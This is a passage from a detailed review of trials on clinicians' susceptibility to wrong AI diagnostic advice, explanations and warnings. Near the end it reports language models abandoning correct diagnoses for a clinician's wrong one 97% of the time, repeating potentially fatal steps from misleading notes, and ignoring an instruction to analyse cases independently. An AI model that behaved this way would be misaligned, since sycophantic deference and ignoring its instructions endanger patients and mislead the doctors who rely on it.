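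They also adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After adjustment, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the plain answer (P = 0.016), and about 2.8 times as high as with the ranked list. So the better advice probably doesn't account for all the benefit. But the adjusted result still combines cases the AI got right with cases it got wrong. The same pattern would appear if radiologists simply followed correct diagnoses more often, and the adherence figures suggest they did.

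The researchers' strictest check kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, in both the diagnosis and the explanation. In those cases, the chain of thought had no significant effect. The sentence reporting the accuracies is garbled and gives two different figures for the plain-answer group. The most plausible reading is 77.6% with no AI, 89.6% with the plain answer, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with the chain of thought. All four percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers if eight cases remained. On that reading, the chain of thought did 4.4 points better than the plain answer and slightly worse than the ranked list.

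Spitzer and colleagues point out that this check is less likely to find an effect because it discards the cases where AI support made the most difference. This is a fair point, since the remaining cases were easier and left less room for improvement. The control group got 77.6% of them right and, judging by the figures above, less than 68% of all 20 cases.

However, the check almost certainly covers only cases where the AI was right, so it also can't show whether reasoning helps radiologists catch errors. The researchers don't mention this limitation. The ranked-list group got about 230 of 240 answers right on these eight cases, although it followed most of the wrong lists it saw. That would hardly be possible if any of the eight had come with a wrong diagnosis.

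### Sound reasoning with a wrong diagnosis

The trial included no case in which the model gave a wrong diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation that the researchers classed as correct. They consider this natural, because the model wrote each explanation to argue for its own conclusion, and a wrong conclusion usually needs a wrong step.

Without wrong diagnoses that had sound reasoning for comparison, the trial can't show whether faulty steps made radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. If radiologists were reading critically, they should reject wrong diagnoses more often when the reasoning is faulty. The plain answers and ranked lists did include wrong diagnoses with both sound and faulty explanations, and radiologists followed them slightly more often when the explanation was also wrong. This is the opposite of what critical reading would produce, although it rests on very few cases.

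The missing combination, an accurate description of the image with a wrong diagnosis, is also the most dangerous one for a doctor. Findings in an image often fit more than one disease, so a model can describe them accurately and still choose the wrong one. A radiologist who checks each statement against the image will find no error. The trial therefore can't show how well an expert's approval of the reasoning protects against a wrong diagnosis when the reasoning has no visible flaw.

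The model in *Deciphering Diagnoses* explained whatever diagnosis it received, so a researcher could create the missing combination by giving it a wrong diagnosis and asking for an argument consistent with the patient's findings. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports a large experiment on medical images in which both the AI's advice and its explanations could be wrong. The experiment compared written explanations, heatmaps and a combination of the two, and distinguished the correctness of the advice from the correctness of the explanation.

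A study by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, published in the journal Radiology in August 2026, gives more direct evidence about persuasive reasoning for wrong diagnoses. According to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, ten readers judged 100 chest cases with help from one of two OpenAI models. GPT-5 was right 76% of the time using radiologists' written descriptions of the images, and GPT-4o was right 27% of the time using the images themselves.

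Song and colleagues scored the quality of each model's reasoning. Higher-quality reasoning reduced the odds of readers rejecting a correct suggestion by about a fifth, but it also made the odds of their accepting an incorrect one 1.71 times as high. In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a mass in her chest wall. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer of soft tissue, and described in detail how the mass looked on the CT scan. The reasoning scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. The patient had a different tumour, which had grown from the lining of the lung.

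Readers with more expertise had about half the odds (0.54) of accepting an incorrect suggestion. The researchers didn't control which suggestions came with good reasoning, so some of the 1.71 may reflect the difficulty of the cases. A model may argue most convincingly for a wrong diagnosis when it closely resembles the true one, and readers would find such cases hard even without the argument. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that detailed reasoning mainly helps specialists find mistakes. If it did, a well-argued wrong diagnosis should have been no more tempting than a poorly argued one.

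## Planted errors in chatbot advice to physicians trained in AI

Many clinicians in the Michigan trial had never heard that AI could be biased, and an obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI fails before they use it. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, tested physicians who had received 20 hours of such teaching. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that those given ChatGPT advice with planted errors scored 14 points lower than those given advice without them. Because the comparison group had good advice rather than no advice, the 14 points don't measure how much the errors lowered scores compared with working alone.

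### Six cases and three errors

The 44 participants were registered physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. Their AI training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. Between 20 June and 15 August 2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For each one, they could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional references. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to recommendations without planted errors and 22 to recommendations with planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

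The trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as "subtle yet clinically significant" and identifiable by trained doctors. The same registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva calls them hallucinations, meaning things a language model makes up. Neither entry gives an example or says whether the recommendations included reasons for the diagnosis. The trial therefore shows what happens when trained physicians can consult faulty chatbot advice, but not whether written reasoning made the errors easier or harder to see.

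For each patient, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Three physicians scored each answer without knowing which group it came from. MedPath lists the points: 18 for the best top diagnosis or 9 for a reasonable one, 1 for each plausible diagnosis on the list, 1 for each correct finding, and up to 1 for each next step. If the scorers counted one finding for and one against each diagnosis, a perfect answer would earn 30 points, 60% of them for the top diagnosis.

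In their April 2025 registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the researchers originally planned to give the top diagnosis at most 2 points, or about 9% of the total on the same assumption. The change made the main score depend much more on whether physicians reached the right diagnosis and less on how they reasoned towards it.

| | Advice without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in points (95% interval) |
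|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted gaps are smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. The researchers don't list in their abstract what they adjusted for, but with 22 people per group, the physicians who got the errors may by chance have been stronger. If the top diagnosis was worth 60% of the marks, it accounts for about 8.6 of the 11.6 points, and the rest of the physicians' answers accounts for the other 3.

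The interval around the 14 points is surprisingly narrow. The researchers report a margin of 5.7 points either way, while treating all 264 answers as independent would give about 6. Six answers from one physician are not independent, which should widen the margin, although adjusting for differences between cases can narrow it again. The true uncertainty may be somewhat larger than reported, but a gap this size is unlikely to be chance.

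### The cases without errors

Both groups received error-free advice on three of the six cases, so the gap averaged over all six understates the gap on the other three. If the groups did equally well on the error-free cases, the gap on the others was twice the average, or 28 points on the main score and about 37 on the top diagnosis.

The researchers report no separate result for the error-free cases in their abstract, and neither registered outcome measures those cases separately. The assumption of equal performance on them could be wrong. A physician who caught one planted error might distrust the next recommendation and reject good advice, in which case some of the gap would come from the error-free cases. The physicians saw the cases in random order, so this could have happened at any point in the session. Separate results would show whether faulty advice harmed physicians' performance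 only on the cases with errors or also made them doubt good advice.

Under the same assumption, that physicians matched the comparison group's average on the three cases without planted errors, they must have scored about 62% on the three with errors, on both measures. Many of their answers to those three cases were therefore right, but some of the right answers came from physicians who never looked at ChatGPT and so never saw the errors. If only 70% consulted it on those cases, and the errors did not affect the rest, the average loss of 28 points would mean a loss of 40 points (28 ÷ 0.7) among those who did.

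### Harm and lost help

Like Gaube and colleagues' first X-ray experiment, the trial had no group working without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the lost benefit of correct advice. The table takes the gap on faulty cases as 28 points, from 85% to 57%, and shows how much of it each effect would account for under three hypothetical scores for physicians working alone.

| Score physicians would have reached alone | Lost help | Harm from the errors |
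|---|---|---|
| 57% | 28 points | 0 points |
| 70% | 15 points | 13 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 23 points |

Even the top row is conceivable, given the results of another trial. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians diagnosed vignettes with either a language model or conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and the others 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If ChatGPT had helped the Lahore physicians by the same amount, the loss of that help would account for nearly all of the 28 points, and the physicians given faulty advice would have been about as accurate as if they had used no AI.

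The physicians with a language model scored about 13 points lower than the comparison group in Lahore, so the cases or the scoring were probably harder, and a model helps more on hard cases. In experiments with an unaided baseline, such as the Michigan trial and the study of British GPs, clinicians did clearly worse with wrong advice than they did alone. Some harm is likely in Lahore too, but the trial can't show how much.

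The researchers conclude that errors "significantly degrade physicians' diagnostic performance". This is right relative to error-free advice, the comparison they set out to make. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a chatbot needs a comparison with doctors who have none.

The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. Of the evidence described so far, only the mammography experiment with instructional videos randomly varied how participants were prepared, and its warnings did not stop wrong suggestions from influencing radiologists. Twenty hours of training that includes practice in evaluating a model's answers is a much more serious attempt. To measure its effect, researchers would have to train half the physicians before the test and half after it.

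### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the trial's central term, "automation bias", may be the wrong name for what happened, because inaccurate information from any source damages reasoning. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter or gets a mislabelled blood result will also tend to make mistakes, and these would not be called automation bias.

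The trial can't resolve this objection because all the wrong information came from one source. Gaube and colleagues varied the stated source of advice in a chest X-ray experiment, and they report in *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* that physicians were susceptible to incorrect advice whether it seemed to come from an AI or a radiologist. But the advisers in that 2021 work were a fictitious image-reading system and a fictitious colleague. Physicians who have used ChatGPT for years may treat its advice differently.

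Settling the matter would take an experiment in which two groups of physicians read the same recommendations, some right and some wrong. One group would believe that ChatGPT wrote them, and the other that an experienced colleague did. A third group would get no recommendations, so that harm from wrong advice could be distinguished from the loss of help that right advice would have given. If wrong advice lowered scores equally under both labels, Zwaan and her co-authors would be right about the name. If physicians followed wrong advice more often when they thought it came from ChatGPT, without a matching increase in how often they followed right advice, something about the machine would be making them less careful.

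Scores alone might not reveal automation bias, because two physicians can give the same wrong answer after very different amounts of checking. The experimenters could also record whether physicians opened a reference or reread the patient's history before accepting a recommendation. If they checked ChatGPT's advice less than a colleague's, the term would fit even if the scores were equal.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the Lahore trial, because the effect of a label is probably smaller than the effect of an error. Qazi and colleagues calculated that 25 physicians per group would be enough to detect a difference of 8 points. Detecting a difference half that size takes about four times as many people.

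The name matters mostly for choosing a remedy. If doctors trust machines too much, it makes sense to teach them about machines or put a warning on the screen. If any plausible wrong statement would mislead them, lessons about AI will help less, and the people who supply the information have to make it more accurate.

### A warning beside each recommendation

The same group tested an on-screen warning in a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). Each physician received six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three vignettes contained deliberate errors. The plan assigned half the physicians to a control group that saw the recommendations in plain text. The others also saw a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on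 standard medical datasets and a coloured confidence signal for each case.

The registration with the same title on ClinicalTrials.Veeva explains how the signal works. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The signal was red if the average was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was at or above that figure but under 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident. For example, if the general accuracy was 80% and the ratings were 90%, 75% and 60%, the average would be 75% and the physician would see red. The physicians also saw a number for each case, which matters because orange covers a wide range of confidence.

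Both additions indicate how much a physician should doubt a recommendation but not which part is doubtful, so the physician still has to find the error. Neither is an explanation in the sense used for heatmaps and written reasoning.

The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). This is reasonably encouraging, though the interval includes benefits too small to matter. The researchers planned for 50 participants in their registration, and Syfrah (2026) still listed that number in late March, about two months before they posted their results. They don't explain in their abstract why they recruited 72. Adding people after looking at the data makes a chance finding more likely, but nothing indicates that they did this.

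### What the average leaves out

The abstract by Qazi and colleagues gives only the average over all six cases, so the separate effects of right and wrong advice remain unknown. Half of the advice was wrong, so the average gain of 7.6 points is the mean of the two effects, and many pairs of effects have that mean. The table shows three invented pairs and what each would mean for a model that was right 90% of the time.

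| Change on wrong advice | Change on right advice | Average in the trial | Average if the model were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | 0 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| +20.0 points | −4.8 points | +7.6 | −2.3 |
| +7.6 points | +7.6 points | +7.6 | +7.6 |

In the first row, the warnings help physicians avoid errors and do no harm. In the second, they also make physicians doubt good advice, and because good advice is far more common in practice than in the trial, the same warnings would lower average accuracy in practice. In the third, the signal increases physicians' trust in good recommendations as much as it alerts them to bad ones. The trial's headline result is compatible with all three rows, and a hospital would want to know which is closest to the truth before buying the software.

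If the whole gain came from the faulty cases, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points, roughly half of the 28 points by which faulty advice seems to have lowered scores in the 2025 trial. The comparison is loose because the two trials used different models and interfaces. The 2026 trial also had no group that received error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the drop in scores from faulty advice the warnings reversed.

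Planted errors probably made the warning look more effective than it would be in practice. The researchers altered recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 and then asked GPT-5.1 and two other models to rate them. A model can easily assign low confidence to an altered sentence, particularly if its own answer would have been different. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 is likely to assign high confidence to it, and the other two models may do the same if they were trained on similar texts. The colours would then fail to warn physicians about the errors that matter most, just as selective prediction would fail with an X-ray model that is confidently biased.

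Johns Hopkins researchers had displayed random confidence levels in their chest X-ray experiment, so the levels could not help physicians spot wrong advice. The Lahore signal was designed to fall when the advice was wrong, and how often it did would explain much of the result. If red appeared on exactly the three faulty cases, the trial measured how physicians respond to a nearly perfect alarm. If it appeared on only one or two of them, the physicians did well with a poor alarm.

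The general accuracy statement and the colours also always appeared together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The statement might have made physicians more careful with every case, or the colours might have directed their attention to particular ones. Only the colours could help anyone distinguish right from wrong advice, because the accuracy figure was the same for every patient. Physicians saw both only if they opened the panel with ChatGPT's recommendation. The software generated all recommendations beforehand so that skill at prompting could not affect the results. This makes the comparison cleaner, but in ordinary use a physician can also question a chatbot, which might expose an error they would miss in a single fixed answer.

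### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Neither Lahore trial told physicians whether their diagnoses were right. On a ward, doctors eventually see what happens to their patients, so repeated failures might teach them to distrust a faulty system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians.

The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, Lyndsay syndrome, and an experimental drug. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug actually worked equally well in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the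 second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. After the last patient, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Working drug, "high sensitivity" | Working drug, "low sensitivity" | Useless drug, "high sensitivity" | Useless drug, "low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 78.3% | 36.8% |
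| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug far more often to patients with the "high sensitivity" label and rated it about 20 points more effective for them. They also rated the useless drug almost as highly as the working one. Their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Someone would arrive at that rating by looking only at treated patients and ignoring those who recovered without the drug.

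In the first experiment, following the label also produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. A group's overall recovery rate is

recovery rate = share treated × 70% + share untreated × 20%.

Based on the shares in the table, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients would be expected to recover, compared with 48% of the others. The label looked right because the physicians had acted on it. They also had little basis for comparison, because on average only about three of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients went without the drug.

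Physicians did not have this excuse in the second experiment, because 70% of both groups recovered whatever the physician did. But physicians who treated more "high sensitivity" patients still saw more of them recover after taking the drug, about 16 of 30 compared with 8. Vinas and colleagues call the resulting belief a causal illusion, in which people overestimate a treatment because they often see it followed by recovery. Physicians who more often gave the useless drug rated it as more effective, with a correlation of 0.57 for "low sensitivity" patients and 0.23 for "high sensitivity" patients. The correlations can't show whether the use or the belief came first, since a physician who believes in a drug will also give it more often.

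The physicians in the first experiment rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 after seeing all 60 outcomes. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted how much the labels influenced which patients they treated. The researchers give averages over all 60 patients, so it is unclear whether physicians had slowly learned to ignore the labels by the end.

This experiment also bears on Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection. In 2025, Vinas and colleagues had used the same task with anonymous internet volunteers, without presenting the classification as the work of an AI. The volunteers were misled in the same way. A false classification can apparently mislead people even when it isn't attributed to an AI, but only a trial that gave the physicians' task both with and without that attribution could show whether it makes the effect worse.

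Vinas and colleagues accept that the physicians may have been acting sensibly. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient history to consult, and had not been told whether anyone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and results from 60 patients may not seem strong enough. This defence justifies the physicians' treatment decisions better than their ratings. A doctor can reasonably follow a protocol while noticing that patients recover just as often without the drug, but these physicians seem not to have noticed that.

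Feedback in medical practice is usually worse than in the experiment. Outcomes arrive days or weeks later, patients leave hospital, and many recover from an illness that the doctor misdiagnosed. A doctor who accepts an AI's false pneumonia diagnosis and prescribes antibiotics will often see the patient improve for some other reason, and may conclude that the AI was right.

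## Where the trials agree and where they differ

In the experiments described so far, wrong advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by 0 to 24 percentage points. The range is partly due to differences in how researchers measured the loss. The table first lists the experiments that had an unaided baseline. The figures for the rest are gaps in accuracy between right and wrong advice, so they look larger. "Not measured" means that the design or the published results can't answer the question.

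| Experiment | Participants | Task | Error | Explanation | Unaided baseline | Effect of wrong advice | Effect of the explanation when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2023 | 457 hospital clinicians | Causes of respiratory failure | Planted bias | Heatmap | Yes | −11.3 points | +2.3 points, not significant |
| Jabbour and colleagues, 2025 | 259 clinicians | Causes of respiratory failure | Natural | None | Yes | −10 points | Not measured |
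| Jacobs and colleagues, 2021 | 220 clinicians, mostly psychiatrists | Choice of antidepressant | Planted | Feature list, prescribing rules or placebo | Yes | −0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1 | −0.036 to +0.029, none clear |
| Tschandl and colleagues, 2020 | 155, mainly doctors | Skin lesions | Planted | None | Yes | −6.3 points | Not measured |
| Micocci and colleagues, 2021 | 50 GPs | Skin lesions | Planted | None | Yes | −24 points | Not measured |
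| Küper and colleagues, 2025 | 223 dermatologists | Skin lesions | Planted | None | Yes | −7 points | Not measured |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2023 | 116 dermatology clinicians | Melanoma or mole | Natural | Named features | Yes | Not measured | Agreement with wrong diagnoses +4.8 points, not significant |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | 623 lay people | Melanoma or mole | Natural | Heatmap, similar photographs or text | Yes | −14.6 points | Extra loss of 0.7 (heatmap) to 6.5 points (text) |
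| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | 153 primary care physicians | Skin conditions | Natural | Heatmap, similar photographs or text | Yes, but only 11.5% correct | Within about 2 points | Too little room to measure |
| Sivaraman and colleagues, 2026 | 228 critical care physicians | Sepsis treatment | Natural | Not varied | Yes | No loss | Not measured |
| Spitzer and colleagues, 2026 | 101 radiologists | CT and MRI cases | Natural | Chain of thought or ranked list | Yes, for all cases together | Not measured | Followed 30% of wrong diagnoses with a chain of thought, 28% with a plain answer |
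| Gaube and colleagues, 2021 | 265 radiologists and other physicians | Chest X-rays | Planted | Written findings, always shown | No | 38 to 40 points below right advice | Not measured |
| Johns Hopkins team, 2022 | 220 radiologists and other physicians | Chest X-rays | Planted | Box or typical example | No | 59 to 69 points below right advice | Box 2.5 points worse than example, not significant |
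| Dratsch and colleagues, 2023 | 27 radiologists | Mammograms | Planted | Optional heatmap, not varied | No | 37 to 60 points below right advice | Not measured |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, 2023 | 92 radiologists | Mammograms | Planted | Heatmap, with or without feature list | No | Ratings moved towards wrong suggestions | No clear recovery |
| Qazi and colleagues, 2025 | 44 physicians trained in AI | Written cases | Planted | Not stated | No | 14 points below error-free advice | Not measured |

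### What the table supports

The best-supported claim is that wrong advice makes clinicians less accurate. Every experiment that could have shown a loss compared with unaided work did, except the one on sepsis. In studies that measured diagnostic accuracy in percentage points, clinicians lost 6 to 24 points. Losses appeared with both planted and natural errors, and in prescribing as well as diagnosis. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a similar result in radiography. Readers who saw a heatmap and a yes-or-no AI decision became 13.4 points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong, while students lost 9.6 points.

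Sánchez concludes more cautiously that the evidence of harm comes from single or weakly designed studies, which can't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Three of the nine main studies in that review tested wrong AI output, and two of those three had no unaided baseline. The table includes more studies with an unaided baseline. Sánchez's caution still applies to the size of the harm, because most participants were answering online surveys.

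There is less evidence that explanations fail to restore the accuracy clinicians lose when the advice is wrong. Six of the experiments compared wrong advice with and without an explanation, and none found a significant recovery, but most were too small to rule out a moderate one. The main exception is Julian Senoner's experiment with lung lesions, in which radiologists who saw heatmaps overruled wrong predictions more often.

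Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and also found mixed results. Of 13 studies that measured whether explanations changed clinicians' performance with an AI, five showed improved performance, six showed no change and two showed worse performance. In the five with improvements, clinicians may have accepted more correct advice rather than caught more errors. Some of the six that showed no change may have been too small to detect one. Several of the experiments above meet the review's criteria, so it isn't independent confirmation of the table.

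*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 scoping review of 57 studies, identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. In one of them, explanations helped clinicians agree with correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. But three of the 11 also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

The claim that explanations make the loss worse has the weakest support. In the table, the feature list, the named skin features, the similar photographs and the written text all moved people towards wrong advice. Only the text had a statistically significant effect, on the gap between right and wrong advice, and the people who read it had no medical training. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which explanations lowered performance more when the AI was wrong. They also found two in which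 explanations of wrong advice lowered clinicians' trust, which ought to protect them.

Lower trust may not stop clinicians from accepting wrong recommendations, however. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study of mostly nurses, clinicians trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. A study that measures only trust could therefore overstate how well an explanation protects against wrong recommendations.

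### Why the losses vary

The clinician's knowledge of the case is the best-supported cause, as the gap between the GPs and the dermatologists suggests. Expertise is also the most studied factor, covered in 34 of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. Of the ten that looked at clinicians' decisions, five found that experts agreed with the AI less often than non-experts did, and five found no clear relationship. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Researchers usually defined experts by years in practice or level of training, which are poor measures of whether a person knows the particular disease on the screen. That may explain some of the inconsistent results.

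The form of the explanation probably matters, but studies disagree about which form is best. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies and reports that similar cases and named medical concepts look more promising than heatmaps, including for automation bias. The experiments in the table don't support that ranking. Lay people who saw similar photographs lost more accuracy when the advice was wrong than those who saw heatmaps, and dermatologists who saw named features agreed with slightly more wrong diagnoses. The review describes its evidence as methodologically fragile, and the studies it covers include clinicians' opinions of explanations as well as their decisions. Jackson and colleagues found two studies that directly compared explanations of individual predictions, and neither found a difference in performance.

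The table shows no sign that people grow warier of an AI that errs often. In Küper and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on 20% of lesions for the GPs and 21% for the dermatologists, yet the GPs lost 24 points and the dermatologists lost 7. In the first Michigan trial, the biased model supplied half of the predictions, and clinicians lost 11.3 points. The error rate could still have an effect, because these experiments differ in many other ways. To isolate it, researchers would have to give two groups the same wrong advice on the same patients and vary only how often the AI erred on the other patients.

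Obvious errors seem easier to resist. Physicians in Festor and colleagues' simulated ward said they would stop 83% of the extreme doses. The random wrong diagnoses that Tschandl and colleagues used, many of them probably implausible, lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, whereas the GPs' two misread lesions lowered it by 24. Obvious flaws seem to help less when they are in the explanation rather than the advice, since clinicians in the first Michigan trial followed the scores even though the explanations highlighted bones. This may be because doctors judge every day whether a treatment suits a patient, but rarely whether a model used the right part of an image.

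### The order of advice

The GPs and dermatologists lost accuracy even though they gave their own answers before seeing the AI's advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) directly compared answering first with seeing the advice first. They gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the diagnoses and next steps the AI suggested before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted their answers into the system, and could revise them after seeing the AI's view. The system also compared the two sets of diagnoses and commented on each.

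The physicians who saw the AI first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The second group's answers before seeing the AI, which served as the unaided baseline, scored 75%. The difference between the first two scores was not significant (P = 0.22), but the researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

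The trial by Everett and colleagues, which they describe as exploratory, doesn't show that seeing the AI's advice first is safer. The AI scored 87% alone, well above the unaided physicians, so following it more would tend to raise their scores, whereas the same habit with a weaker AI would lower them. The researchers planted no errors and don't report separate results for the cases the AI got wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12.

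Showing the AI the physician's diagnoses first also caused a problem. In a check of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where it had seen them and in 3% of those where it hadn't. The system's instructions told the AI to analyse the case independently, but it apparently did not.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used simulations without human participants to study how clinicians' notes affect AI diagnoses. They gave 61 published hospital cases to 21 versions of eight language models, first alone and then with a clinician's notes. When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it in their own lists 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. With an expert's notes,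 the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 points more often, but some of that gain was copying because the notes contained the diagnosis.

The misleading notes also proposed harmful next steps, which clinicians had graded by how badly they could hurt a patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting.

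Lopez and colleagues then tested whether models would abandon a correct diagnosis when a clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o switched to the wrong diagnosis 97% of the time, so a doctor learns almost nothing when a model like it agrees. Versions of GPT-5 that reason at length switched only 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician was right, they accepted the correction only about 27% of the time. In a further test, bad notes made three models less accurate, and adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure largely restored their accuracy.

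Answering before seeing the AI's diagnosis protects the doctor's judgement only if the doctor then weighs the two answers against each other, and it protects the AI's diagnosis only if the AI doesn't see the doctor's answer. Lopez and colleagues recommend that clinicians using easily swayed models get the AI's diagnoses before entering their own reasoning. A doctor could write down an answer privately first, so that neither answer influenced the other, but none of these trials tested that arrangement with wrong AI advice.

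### How clinicians come to accept wrong advice

Anchoring, in which early information pulls later judgements towards it, is the explanation researchers mention most often. Everett and colleagues suggest that the AI's diagnoses are more persuasive when they come before the physician's own. If anchoring were the main cause, people who saw wrong advice first would do clearly worse than people who answered before seeing it. Xu and colleagues found a difference in that direction among lay people, but it was not significant after adjustment. Anchoring also doesn't easily explain why GPs abandoned correct diagnoses they had already entered.

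Wrong advice may also lead clinicians to look for signs that confirm it, as Gaube and colleagues suspected with the chest X-rays. The evidence is mostly indirect. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a study by Wysocki and others that identified confirmation bias as a risk of explanations, alongside benefits such as helping clinicians make sense of ambiguous cases. A direct test would record where clinicians looked before and after they saw wrong advice, and whether they reported findings that weren't there.

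Some clinicians doubt the advice and follow it anyway. The nurses trusted wrong recommendations less, and radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment gave wrong diagnoses lower ratings, which fits this pattern. The researchers who ran the nurse pilot suggest that people may accept a recommendation they don't fully trust because it sounds plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. These reasons call for different remedies, since more time would help a clinician who wants to save effort but not one who lacks the knowledge to check. Sánchez cites research suggesting that gaps in knowledge contribute about as much to diagnostic errors as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

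A clinician may make the same mistake as the AI without being influenced by it, because hard cases mislead both. A study of simulated consultations shows how common this can be.

### Evidence from closer to the clinic

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, an AI listened in and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons. In the other 120, the AI still produced suggestions, but the physicians never saw them. This made it possible to count how often physicians reached the AI's wrong diagnosis without seeing it.

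| AI's suggestion | First diagnosis matched it, suggestion hidden | First diagnosis matched it, suggestion shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened even if the physicians had not seen them. Seeing a wrong suggestion raised agreement by about 17 percentage points, although the adjusted difference was not significant (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8). Seeing a right suggestion raised it by about 18 points. The physicians seem to have moved towards the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong, so seeing its suggestions barely helped them tell the two apart. Every suggestion came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether the explanations made a difference.

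The AI still helped overall. The physicians included the correct diagnosis among their three in about 75% of consultations with the AI and 62% without it. The paper reports that the AI helped most on the hardest cases and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest. However, easy cases were defined as those that unaided physicians in the same study got right, with only about three unaided consultations per case. Some cases will have looked easy by luck, and the AI group would then appear to do worse on them even if the AI had no effect. The physicians also had no access to reference works, and the paper's author affiliations include the assistant's maker.

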